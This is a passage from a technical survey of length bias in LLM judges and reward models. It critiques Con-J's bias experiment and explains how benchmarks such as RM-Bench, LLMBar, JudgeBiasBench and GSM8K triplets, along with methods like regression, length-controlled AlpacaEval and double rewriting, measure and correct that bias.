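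Ye and colleagues don't give the same split for the untrained model or for judges trained on unbiased data, so some of the 9.2-point gap may not come from the planted bias. For example, short wrong solutions may be easier to spot because they skip steps. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the two versions, which judged the same pairs after training on data with the same bias. Even for that comparison, the paper reports neither the number of pairs in each group nor a margin of error.

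### Length mixed with formatting

The text added to test for verbosity bias may have changed more than the answer's length. In the main text, Ye and colleagues describe it as a rephrasing that contains no new information. But the prompt printed in the appendix is "Please summarize the input by listing the key points in a numbered format." If the team used this prompt, the chosen answer gained a numbered list and a closing summary as well as extra words.

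A model trained on such data could learn to favor any of these features. A judge that prefers answers ending in a numbered list would fail the reversed test just as badly as one that prefers long answers, because the wrong answer in that test is long and ends in a numbered list. The two preferences would have different effects in use, since a long essay without a list would benefit only from the preference for length.

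Ye and colleagues say they followed the procedure of Zheng and colleagues, who avoided much of this problem. Zheng and colleagues started with 23 answers that already contained a numbered list and put rephrased versions of the list items in front of the old ones, so the main difference was repetition. In Con-J's experiment, the original answer may have had no list.

The breakdown by length partly addresses this objection. It uses unmodified test answers, with no planted summaries, and the judge without rationales still did far better when the right answer was longer, so that judge seems to have learned more than to look for the planted list. But longer solutions in ordinary data may also contain more numbered steps, and without the matching figures for unbiased training, it is impossible to tell how much of the preference was already there.

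To test the effect of formatting, the team could have inserted the same restatement as running text in one run and as a numbered list in another, with the same number of words. If a judge failed equally on both, formatting would be an unlikely explanation for the failures.

### How fair is the comparison with the scalar model?

Con-J and the scalar model were trained at different learning rates, as well as expressing their verdicts differently. The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's weights. According to the conference paper, the peak rate was 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the scalar model, 18 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used for Con-J. A model that stays closer to its starting point may absorb less of any pattern in the new data, including a planted bias, so some of Con-J's robustness could come from its lower learning rate.

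The difference in how much training changes the two models is probably smaller than the learning rates suggest, because their batch sizes also differ. The scalar model processes 128 examples per update and Con-J 24, so Con-J makes about five updates for each one the scalar model makes on the same number of examples. Both models also fitted the biased training data almost perfectly, which rules out the simplest version of the objection, that Con-J had hardly trained at all.

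Equal learning rates wouldn't necessarily have made the comparison fair, because the two losses behave differently. Ye and colleagues say their settings follow common practice for models of this size. A stronger test would train each kind of model at several learning rates and compare versions with the same accuracy on unbiased data. If Con-J still did better on the reversed pairs, the training settings would be a less likely cause.

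The two versions of the paper also differ on the settings. The preprint by Ye and colleagues gives one peak learning rate, 9 × 10⁻⁶, without distinguishing between the models, and reports the same rate for the bias experiment. The conference version gives the two separate rates but doesn't specify which ones apply to the bias experiment. The main accuracy figures are identical in both versions, so the later text may simply correct the earlier description. Anyone repeating the bias experiment would need to check the released code.

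The type of scalar model used in the bias experiment is also unclear. The main comparison included one that scores each answer separately and one that takes both together, but the description of the bias experiment mentions only "SM", the paper's abbreviation for scalar model. Con-J always receives both answers. If the scalar model in the bias experiment received only one at a time, Con-J had the further advantage of being able to compare a padded solution directly with the other answer.

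These doubts matter less for the effect of rationales, because both versions of Con-J start from the same model, are trained with DPO and are given both answers. But the version without rationales is not trained on them and doesn't write them when it judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from learning to write rationales or from having them available when judging.

The breakdown by length has no row for the scalar model, so the study's clearest numbers compare two generative judges. For length, the comparison between generative and scalar models depends on the curves. The scalar model's gap might have been close to the 35.9 points of Con-J without rationales, since the two learn in similar ways, or larger if the new output layer makes a model more dependent on its training labels.

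All the bias tests also used one base model and one subject, mathematics, where a judge can check the working. Con-J's clearest lead in ordinary accuracy was in text creation, where there is no working to check, and Ye and colleagues ran no bias test there. Later benchmarks have not filled this gap. Zhang and colleagues measured the public Con-J's accuracy but not its length bias. Zhou and colleagues tested 11 generative and 7 scalar judges for length bias, but did not include Con-J.

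## How are test sets built in which length and quality point in opposite directions?

Suppose a test set has 200 preference pairs, and the better answer is the longer one in 140 of them. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 70%. So does a judge that picks the better answer 70% of the time, whatever its length. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter tells these judges apart.

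| Judge | Better answer longer (140 pairs) | Better answer shorter (60 pairs) | All 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only counts words | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Equally accurate at any length | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Leans towards length | 80% | 47% | 70% |

The last row is the most realistic, and it is close to the result for Con-J without rationales.

Anyone with labelled pairs can split the results this way, but the two groups may differ in more than length. A short answer may win because the long one contains a single false statement, which is easy to miss. A judge with no length bias could do worse on these pairs because they are harder. The estimate for the smaller group is also rough. With 60 pairs, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Researchers therefore construct pairs in which they control the length of each answer.

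### Equal lengths and shorter correct answers

A test set can include only pairs whose answers are about equally long. Always picking the longer answer then gives a score of about 50%, so a higher score must come from something else. But such a test has no pairs with a long wrong answer and a short right one, so a judge can do well on it and still prefer the long wrong answer.

The two answers needn't be exactly the same length. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) grouped pairs by how much longer the wrong answer was and measured a judge's accuracy in each group. Length began to affect accuracy once the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one. They used this ratio as a limit when testing for other biases, and Zhou and colleagues later adopted it for JudgeBiasBench. But the limit comes from a single judge with 8 billion parameters, and other judges may react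 to smaller differences.

Unlike pairs matched for length, pairs whose better answer is shorter make a judge choose between length and quality. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets all of these pairs wrong, but one overcorrected to always pick the shorter answer gets them all right. The test set therefore also needs pairs whose better answer is longer.

### Padding one answer

To pad a pair, researchers make one of the two answers longer without adding anything useful. The judge compares the answers in both the original pair and the padded pair. The prompt and the other answer stay the same, so a systematic change in the verdicts must come from the edit.

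Padding the worse answer makes a judge that favours length less accurate. Padding the better answer makes that judge more accurate, but makes a judge that penalises length less accurate.

Padding an answer by repeating a passage adds no information, but a judge may rightly penalise the repetition, as GPT-4 did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A wordier rewrite reads more naturally, but it may add a useful explanation or introduce a mistake. It may also differ from the original in tone and polish, because a language model wrote it.

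*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewrites of the same answer to reduce the effect of any polish that rewriting adds. A language model lengthens the answer while keeping its facts and its position, then shortens the long version. Both versions have been rewritten, so any added polish should affect both.

If the two versions are equally good, a reward model without a length bias should choose each about half the time. An ordinary reward model scored 24.6% on this test, and one that Lu and colleagues had trained to attend more closely to the prompt scored 48.0%. They call these figures accuracy without saying which version counts as correct. Whichever it is, the ordinary model strongly preferred one version, and the other model had almost no preference.

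A model could also be indifferent to length because its choices don't depend on the answers at all. Lu and colleagues therefore added a third version, which is long but drifts off topic. The ordinary model preferred the long version that stayed on topic in only 50.0% of comparisons, and their own model did so in 64.2%.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, combines matched pairs of answers with pairs in which length favours either the right or the wrong answer. The paper introduces the problem with three descriptions of the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, each scored by a scalar reward model. The first correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and scored 4.47. The third keeps the error, adds a closing remark about the paradoxical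 nature of quantum mechanics, and got the highest score, 4.66.

Each item in RM-Bench starts with a correct and an incorrect answer, usually both by GPT-4o. Many earlier test sets took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a judge could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues obtained the incorrect answers differently in each subject:

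- For general chat, they used a long prompt full of examples to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its correct answers. Human annotators then checked both versions.
- For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and picked one right and one wrong. Known solutions and automatic tests of the code settled which was which.
- For safety, they paired helpful answers to harmless questions with needless refusals, and refusals of harmful requests with harmful answers. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful ones.

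GPT-4o's usual answers are detailed and use Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. With three styles for each answer, every prompt gives nine comparisons.

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
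| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the right answer has a more elaborate style than the wrong one, and the hard comparisons swap the styles. A judge that always picks the more elaborate answer scores 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones, and a judge that always picks the plainer answer does the reverse. RM-Bench can therefore detect both a preference for elaborate answers and an overcorrection towards plainer ones.

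Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, trained a scalar reward model in the usual way from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It averaged 69.0% on RM-Bench, but scored 91.3% on the easy comparisons, 74.4% on the normal ones and 41.3% on the hard ones.

These scores don't isolate length, because two of the three hard comparisons also give the wrong answer better formatting. The only one that leaves Markdown out pits a concise right answer against a detailed wrong one in plain text. Even there, the difference in length varies greatly by subject:

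| Subject | Concise right answer (average tokens) | Detailed wrong answer (average tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 406 | 10.2 |
| Safety | 25 | 183 | 7.3 |
| Mathematics | 319 | 504 | 1.6 |
| Code | 503 | 623 | 1.2 |

In mathematics and code, the average wrong answer is less than twice as long as the right one. Park and colleagues estimate that length should have little effect there, so a good hard score in code is a poor measure of length bias. In chat, the wrong answer is ten times as long, but the right answer, a 40-token summary, may leave out much of what made the full answer useful.

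The normal comparisons pair answers of the same style, but their lengths can still differ. In chat, the detailed plain answers average 351 tokens when right and 406 when wrong, so a preference for length could slightly lower the normal score too.

### Adversarial pairs

Another way to build a hard test is to look for wrong answers that fool judges. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this for LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the user's instruction. They took 100 of these pairs from existing preference data and corrected them where necessary. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning the wrong answer has superficially appealing qualities, such as a polished tone or a neat layout.

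To build the largest adversarial group, which has 134 pairs, the team matched each instruction with a similar but different one from the same dataset. They then paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with a reply to the other instruction, usually from a stronger model. That reply is well written but answers the wrong question. For 92 more pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answer directly for another 47 pairs, and the team constructed the last 46 pairs by hand.

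To keep only difficult pairs, Zeng and colleagues had four ChatGPT-based judges compare the answers in each automatically generated pair, in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked and edited the remaining pairs themselves. On a sample of 80 pairs from the finished set, two experts agreed on the better answer 94% of the time, compared with 63% for annotators on MT-Bench.

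LLMBar doesn't control length, so a judge may fail on it because of an answer's tone, layout or length, or because it misread the instruction. EvalBiasBench, which Park and colleagues introduced alongside their OffsetBias training data, separates some of these causes. The team collected errors that six judges made on existing test sets, guessed which feature caused each error, and tested each guess on further examples. This gave them six types of bias and 80 pairs of answers, which they edited until the whole team agreed on the right answer in each pair.

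Only 17 of EvalBiasBench's 80 pairs test length bias. Each pair appears twice, once in each answer order, which removes any advantage from the order but doesn't add new cases. A judge that gets 14 of the 17 right scores 82%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 94%. Park and colleagues recommend EvalBiasBench only as a supporting test, partly because people crafted some of the deceptive answers and real chatbots may not produce similar ones.

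### The GSM8K triplets

Fein and colleagues built their test from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with single-number answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, attempt each problem 100 times and checked the results against the known answers. For each problem, they picked one wrong and one correct solution. This works only for problems the model solves sometimes but not always, which excludes the easiest and the hardest. Using the same model for both solutions has the advantage that their style is similar.

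The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context. The prompt included the instruction "Make it at least 2–3 times longer while keeping the same answer." The result is a triplet:

| Solution | Average length (words) |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 183.9 |
| Correct | 171.1 |
| Correct, padded | 477.3 |

A reward model scores all three solutions. Fein and colleagues count how often the ordinary correct solution beats the wrong one, and how often the padded correct solution does. The first pair is nearly matched for length, while in the second the correct solution is about 2.6 times as long as the wrong one. A model without a length bias should do equally well on both comparisons. Doing better on the second indicates a preference for length, and doing worse indicates a penalty for length, which is how Fein and colleagues found overcorrection in newer models.

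The triplets never pair a long wrong solution with a short correct one, so a preference for length never favors the wrong solution and is hard to detect in an accurate model. If a model already picks the correct solution in 95% of the matched comparisons, a preference for length can raise its accuracy by at most 5 points. The same preference could lower its accuracy by far more if the wrong solution were the padded one. Padding the wrong solutions as well would take little extra work and would allow all four combinations of length and correctness.

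### JudgeBiasBench and the bias sensitivity rate

For each bias that depends on the wording of the answers, Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large dataset with human preference labels. In the length test, Gemini-2.0-Flash made the chosen answer less wordy and the rejected answer longer, so that length favours the rejected answer. They instructed the model to preserve the rest of the content as far as possible.

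Such rewriting can accidentally make the rejected answer better than the chosen one, so Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judge every rewritten pair. They kept only the pairs where Gemini's verdict matched the original human label. Of the 500 length pairs, 291 remained, the fewest for any of the twelve biases.

Each judge then gives a verdict on the original pair and on the rewritten one. Zhou and colleagues summarise the results with the bias sensitivity rate:

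bias sensitivity rate = (verdicts right on the original pair but wrong on the rewritten pair) / (verdicts right on the original pair)

Suppose a judge is right on 220 of the 291 original pairs, and 44 of those verdicts become wrong after rewriting. Its bias sensitivity rate is 44/220, or 20%. The 71 pairs it got wrong at the start don't count, in keeping with Zhou and colleagues' distinction between bias and judgment error.

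The bias sensitivity rate also leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right. If 30 of the 71 wrong verdicts became right after rewriting, overall accuracy would fall only from 75.6% to 70.8%. Changes in both directions suggest that the judge is inconsistent as well as biased. An unbiased judge that guesses at random would have a rate of about 50%.

Inconsistency matters most for generative judges, which can give different verdicts on the same pair if their text is sampled at random. If a judge reverses 8% of its correct verdicts when rerun on the original pairs, a reversal rate of 8% on the length test is no evidence of bias. A scalar model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so it has no such background rate of reversals. A fair comparison would report each generative judge's background rate next to its result on the length test.

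The length test also checks only for bias towards long answers, so a judge biased against them can get a rate close to zero. Some of Zhou and colleagues' results may reflect this problem. Across the biases they tested, a scalar model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.8% on the original pairs and 60.0% on the altered ones after ordinary training. When they added rejected answers with misleading features to the training data, the scores were 77.2% and 83.7%.

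A model that ignored the misleading features should score about the same on both sets. The higher score on altered pairs suggests that the trained model learned to penalize answers with these features. The filter may explain part of the gain, because it removed altered pairs that Gemini-2.5-Pro got wrong and so may have left the easier ones. Testing the model on pairs in which the better answer has these features would help show whether it penalizes them.

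### When rewriting changes quality

A test based on rewriting relies on the assumption that only the length has changed. JudgeBiasBench shortens the chosen answer and lengthens the rejected one. The chosen answer may have won because of its detail, which shortening can remove, and lengthening the rejected answer can fill a gap that made it worse. Even if the chosen answer remains better, the difference in quality may shrink.

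Rewriting can produce what looks like length bias if it narrows the chosen answer's lead in quality. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula with quality as the only input, so the judge has no length bias. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the judge picks it with probability 0.88. If rewriting cuts the lead to half a point, the probability falls to 0.62. When the verdicts on the two versions are independent, the judge reverses about 38% of its correct verdicts, compared with 12% if the lead had stayed at two points. The filter wouldn't necessarily remove these pairs, because the chosen answer is still better.

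Padding may introduce mistakes into the GSM8K triplets. A small model that often fails on the same problems wrote the padded solutions, and Fein and colleagues describe checking only the original ones. If some padded solutions contain errors, a reward model may be right to score them lower, and the apparent overcorrection would be partly due to those errors. Checking the final number would catch only some of them, since a faulty explanation can still end with the right result.

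Simple rules can replace free rewriting by a language model. Liu, Miao and colleagues use fixed substitutions to remove surface features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the chosen answer. They keep an edited version only if it stays close to the original and, in mathematics and code, preserves key elements such as numbers. Rules make the changes easier to inspect, but they are better at removing stock phrases than at writing 300 words of natural padding. The *DynaCF* paper acknowledges that its edits can still delete useful information or fail to fully remove the unwanted feature.

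### When a generative judge filters the pairs

In JudgeBiasBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro may reject a rewritten pair because the rewriting reversed the order of quality, because its judgment differed from the human label from the start, or because the extra length biased its judgment. Discarding the pair improves the test in the first case, but in the third it removes the kind of pair the test is meant to contain. The 209 discarded length pairs may include all three kinds, and JudgeBiasBench doesn't separate them.

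Such a filter can favour judges that resemble the one doing the filtering. Suppose the short answer is still better in 100 rewritten pairs, but length misleads the filtering judge in 20 of them, so 80 remain. Two other judges each fall for the long answer in 30 of the original 100:

- A similar judge fails on the same 20 pairs and on 10 others. Only those 10 are left in the test, so its measured failure rate is 10/80, or 12.5%.
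- An unrelated judge fails on 30 pairs that have no connection with the filter's mistakes. On average, 24 of them are left, so its measured failure rate is 24/80, or 30%.

Filtering a test set with Gemini can make one of two equally biased judges look much better than the other. Zhou and colleagues tested no Gemini models as judges, which rules out the most obvious advantage, but other large chat models may share some of Gemini's habits because they learned from similar data. If scalar reward models share fewer of those habits, the filter would make generative judges look more robust by comparison. The size of this effect is unknown.

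LLMBar could be skewed in the opposite direction, because its filter kept pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got wrong. Zeng and colleagues note that this makes the adversarial set harder for such judges. They also warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage when judging wrong answers it wrote itself.

Human reviewers could examine a sample of the pairs that the filter in JudgeBiasBench discarded. If the short answer is still better in many of them, the filter has removed valid tests. Researchers could also repeat the filtering with a scalar model and see whether the ranking of the judges changes.

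### From mathematics to open-ended tasks

School mathematics problems do not need such a filter, because their known answers show which solution is right. However, they cover a narrow range of tasks. A capable judge can solve a school problem itself, so it may pass the GSM8K test and still favour length when it compares poems or advice on a difficult conversation. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

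The chat questions in RM-Bench and the instructions in LLMBar are closer to everyday use. One answer is still clearly better, because the other contains a factual error or ignores the instruction. But requiring a clear fault excludes close comparisons, where length probably matters most. When building LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues changed or discarded pairs in which neither answer was objectively better.

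Researchers can still use close pairs in a padding test, because the test doesn't require a correct verdict. They can pad each answer in turn and count how often the judge's choice moves towards the padded answer or away from it. They would have to ensure the padding adds nothing of value, which is harder when a good answer has no fixed content.

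## How much of a judge's verdict is due to length?

A test set can show that length changes some of a judge's verdicts. To say how much length contributes, researchers must estimate what the judge would have decided if the lengths had been different. They can correlate scores with length, fit a regression to the verdicts, or rewrite the answers to change their length. Correlation takes the least work but relies on the strongest assumptions.

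### Correlation between reward and length

A correlation of +1 means that reward rises in a straight line with length, and a correlation of 0 means there is no linear trend. Researchers can compute a pooled correlation over all answers to all prompts, or they can compute the correlation separately for each prompt's answers and average the results to get the within-prompt correlation.

Both figures measure bias only if length is unrelated to quality among the answers compared. The pooled correlation also requires scores to be comparable between prompts, which preference labels don't ensure. Lamparth and colleagues point out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves a reward model's fit to the labels unchanged, because the labels only compare answers to the same prompt. Such constants can change the pooled correlation but not the within-prompt one.

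In the following invented example, one prompt asks for a quick fact and the other for a detailed explanation. The last column shows each reward minus 0.0127 per word, which is the slope of the best-fit line of reward against length for all four answers.

| Prompt | Words | Reward | Reward after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Quick fact | 40 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Detailed explanation | 300 | 5.00 | 1.18 |
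| Detailed explanation | 400 | 5.50 | 0.41 |

After the subtraction, the pooled correlation between length and reward falls from 0.99 to 0. But the slope of 0.0127 per word mostly reflects the difference between the two prompts. Within each prompt, reward rose by only 0.005 per word, so subtracting 0.0127 overcorrects and makes the shorter answer win on both prompts, where the longer one won before.

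*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) proposed a more flexible version of this subtraction. For each answer, the method fits a line to the rewards of the answers closest to it in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It refits the line a few times to reduce the influence of outliers, then subtracts the line's value at that answer's length from the answer's reward. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length.

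Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated this calibration on five scalar reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the team fitted the calibration on one set of prompts and tested it on another. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a success. The within-prompt correlations look quite different:

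| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

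On AlpacaEval, the four strongest models (all but DeBERTa) ended with negative correlations, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, the same four ended with larger, positive correlations. This may be because harder mathematics problems have longer solutions and lower scores. Length would then correlate with low reward across problems, and the calibration would compensate by adding a bonus for length.

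The within-prompt correlation matters more for best-of-N sampling, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of the 64 answers before and after calibration, then compared the two picks on AlpacaEval with an adjustment for length. The picks after calibration won 51.2% of comparisons for the smallest Skywork model and 50.4% for DeBERTa, but only 48.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 and 48.2% for the Qwen3 8B model. The remaining model showed no clear change. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 and changed by at most 0.6 points for the others. Most of these effects are small, but the near-zero pooled correlation did not indicate which models would get worse.

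The team also tested a correction by Fein and colleagues, which compares long and short answers to the same prompt and removes the direction in the model's internal state that separates them. On AlpacaEval, it moved all five within-prompt correlations towards zero. For four models the picks improved, winning 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B-RB2, the correlation shrank to −0.011 but the new picks won 46.2%, so a within-prompt correlation close to zero does not guarantee better picks.

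### Regression at equal length

A regression estimates how the chance of a given verdict changes with the difference in length. Take pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Let P be the probability that the judge picks it, and let Δ be the number of words by which it is longer than the other answer (negative if it is shorter). Logistic regression fits

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × Δ

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when P is 0.5. When the answers are equally long, Δ is 0, so the log-odds equal the intercept β₀. The slope β₁ is the change in log-odds per extra word. Suppose β₀ is 1.1 and β₁ is 0.004. The judge then picks the better answer 75% of the time when both answers are equally long, 87% when the better one is 200 words longer, and 57% when it is 200 words shorter.

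*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) used this regression to check a study of social bias. In one test, reward models read a short context and chose between a stereotypical continuation and an unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentences averaged 6.6 words and the stereotypical continuations 8.4, so an apparent preference for the stereotype might have been a preference for length.

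Length did not explain the models' preferences. One Skywork model picked the unrelated sentence 13% of the time, and the regression's estimate for sentences of equal length was also 13%. The largest change among the five models studied in depth was from 56% to 58%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez then replaced the unrelated sentences with others as long as the stereotypical ones, and every model still preferred the same kind of sentence. This second check doesn't depend on the regression having the right form.

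Length can affect a model's verdicts even if its accuracy changes little at equal length. In another of their tests, the models had to pick the more pleasant of two situations. All five favoured the longer description, and each extra token added 0.07 to 0.14 to its log-odds of being picked. At that rate, ten extra tokens would raise a 50% chance to between 67% and 80%. Yet accuracy at equal length was within 3 points of the original accuracy, because the better and worse descriptions had almost the same average length. The slope is therefore needed to measure how strongly verdicts vary with length, since the intercept only shows how far length distorts the result of a particular test.

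The regression assumes that log-odds change linearly with length, which may be wrong. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that the reward of an uncorrected model rises little beyond about 100 tokens. The regression also needs some pairs of answers with similar lengths. In the legal comparisons of JudgmentBench, the better draft was almost always longer, so an estimate of the verdict at equal length would be mostly extrapolation.

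### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has a judge compare a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model and reports the chatbot's win rate. Developers could raise this rate by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a regression to adjust for this. Its model of each verdict has three parts, which *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out:

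log-odds of a win = difference in ability + φ × tanh(scaled difference in length) + effect of the instruction's difficulty

The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. A difference of one unit contributes 0.76φ, and a difference of three contributes almost exactly φ. After fitting the model, AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win probabilities. If φ is 1 and one of two equally able chatbots always writes answers one unit longer, that chatbot's raw win rate is 68% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

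According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. The adjusted ranking is closer to human votes, although people may favour long answers too. The adjustment is incomplete, however. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was instructed to write.

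Raw and length-controlled win rates can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a chatbot has improved. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences labelled by a small reward model called GRM. When they subtracted a fixed penalty per character from GRM's scores, the trained model's answers became 28% shorter. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but its raw win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Which figure is the better guide depends on whether the lost text was useful.

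### How controlling for length can remove quality

Suppose a judge's verdicts depend only on quality:

log(P / (1 − P)) = 2 × (quality lead of the better answer)

Suppose also that this lead is 0.55 points when the answers are equally long and grows by 0.2 points for every 100 extra words, because the longer answers cover more. The log-odds are then 1.1 + 0.004 × Δ, the same as in the earlier example, although length itself doesn't influence this judge. A regression can't distinguish this judge from one that counts words. Setting the length term to zero would remove the credit the judge rightly gave for coverage.

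Adding a measure of coverage to the regression would help, but length can still pick up any quality that the measure misses.

Shinoda and colleagues found that correcting for length can have drawbacks. They applied the calibration from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to GRM and a larger reward model, FsfairX, and tested both on RM-Bench, where the right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in easy comparisons and plainer in hard ones.

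| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, calibrated | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, calibrated | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

Calibration left the average accuracy of FsfairX unchanged but reversed its bias, so it now does worse when the right answer is the more elaborate one. The same method brought GRM close to equal accuracy whether the right answer was more or less elaborate. On RewardBench, calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.0% where the better answer was shorter, and lowered it only from 95.1% to 93.5% where the better answer was longer.

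### Rewriting an answer twice

Rewriting an answer changes its length directly, so researchers don't have to rely on the lengths already in the data. But the language model that rewrites the answer may also polish it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by rewriting each answer twice, first to the other length and then back, and comparing the two rewrites without using the original.

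Let S and L be the rewards that the answer's content earns when it is short and when it is long, so that L − S is the effect of length. Let E stand for the reward from everything else that rewriting might change. For an answer that starts out short, the three rewards are

original: S + E₀
long rewrite: L + E₁
short rewrite of the long rewrite: S + E₂

Comparing the long rewrite with the original gives (L − S) + (E₁ − E₀), which includes the effect of any polish that rewriting adds. Comparing the two rewrites gives (L − S) + (E₁ − E₂). If both rewrites add the same polish on average, E₁ and E₂ cancel and only the effect of length remains.

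For example, suppose the extra length is worth 0.3 points and polish is worth 1.0.

| | Answer that starts short | Answer that starts long |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Rewritten to the other length | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Rewritten back | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Long minus short, using the original and one rewrite | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Long minus short, using both rewrites | +0.3 | +0.3 |

With one rewrite, the result depends on how many of the original answers are short. If 80% are, the average estimate is 0.9, three times the true effect. JudgeBiasBench has this weakness because Zhou and colleagues rewrite each pair only once, so their bias sensitivity rate includes any effect of the rewriting itself. Lu and colleagues avoid this by comparing two rewrites.

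Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When it was rewritten again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore appears to lower the score by 2.0 points if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but has no effect if the two rewrites are compared.

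They also tested length, using a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model because length should hardly affect its output. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the simple difference between the average scores of long and short reviews grew. The estimate from one rewrite drifted slightly below zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero throughout.

On real reward models, the double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from simple comparisons. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. This goes further than their results allow, because they report only average effects. If extra length raises the reward on half of the prompts and lowers it on the other half, the average effect can be zero even though length changes many verdicts. Lengthening a short answer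 may also have a different effect from shortening a long one, so Reber and colleagues recommend choosing which effect to measure.

### When the errors don't cancel

The method assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward does not depend on the answer's length.

The first assumption is doubtful for length, because lengthening and shortening are different tasks. A model may add a helpful example when it lengthens an answer, then cut that example when it shortens the answer again. If the example is worth 0.5 points, the long rewrite in the table scores 3.8 instead of 3.3, and the estimated effect of length rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The second rewrite can't correct this, because it removes the example along with the extra words. Tests of other features have the same problem. *VoirDire* (2026) notes that GPT-4 rewrites meant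 to add formatting or references can also rephrase or expand an answer, so these tests may partly measure length.

The second assumption fails if, for example, a judge gives more credit for polish in a long answer than in a short one. The comparison then measures the effect of length on polished text, which may differ from its effect on the original answers.

The original and the second rewrite should have the same length, so a difference in their rewards reveals unintended changes, though it doesn't show whether those changes cancel. Reading a sample of the rewrites can show whether the long versions contain new claims.

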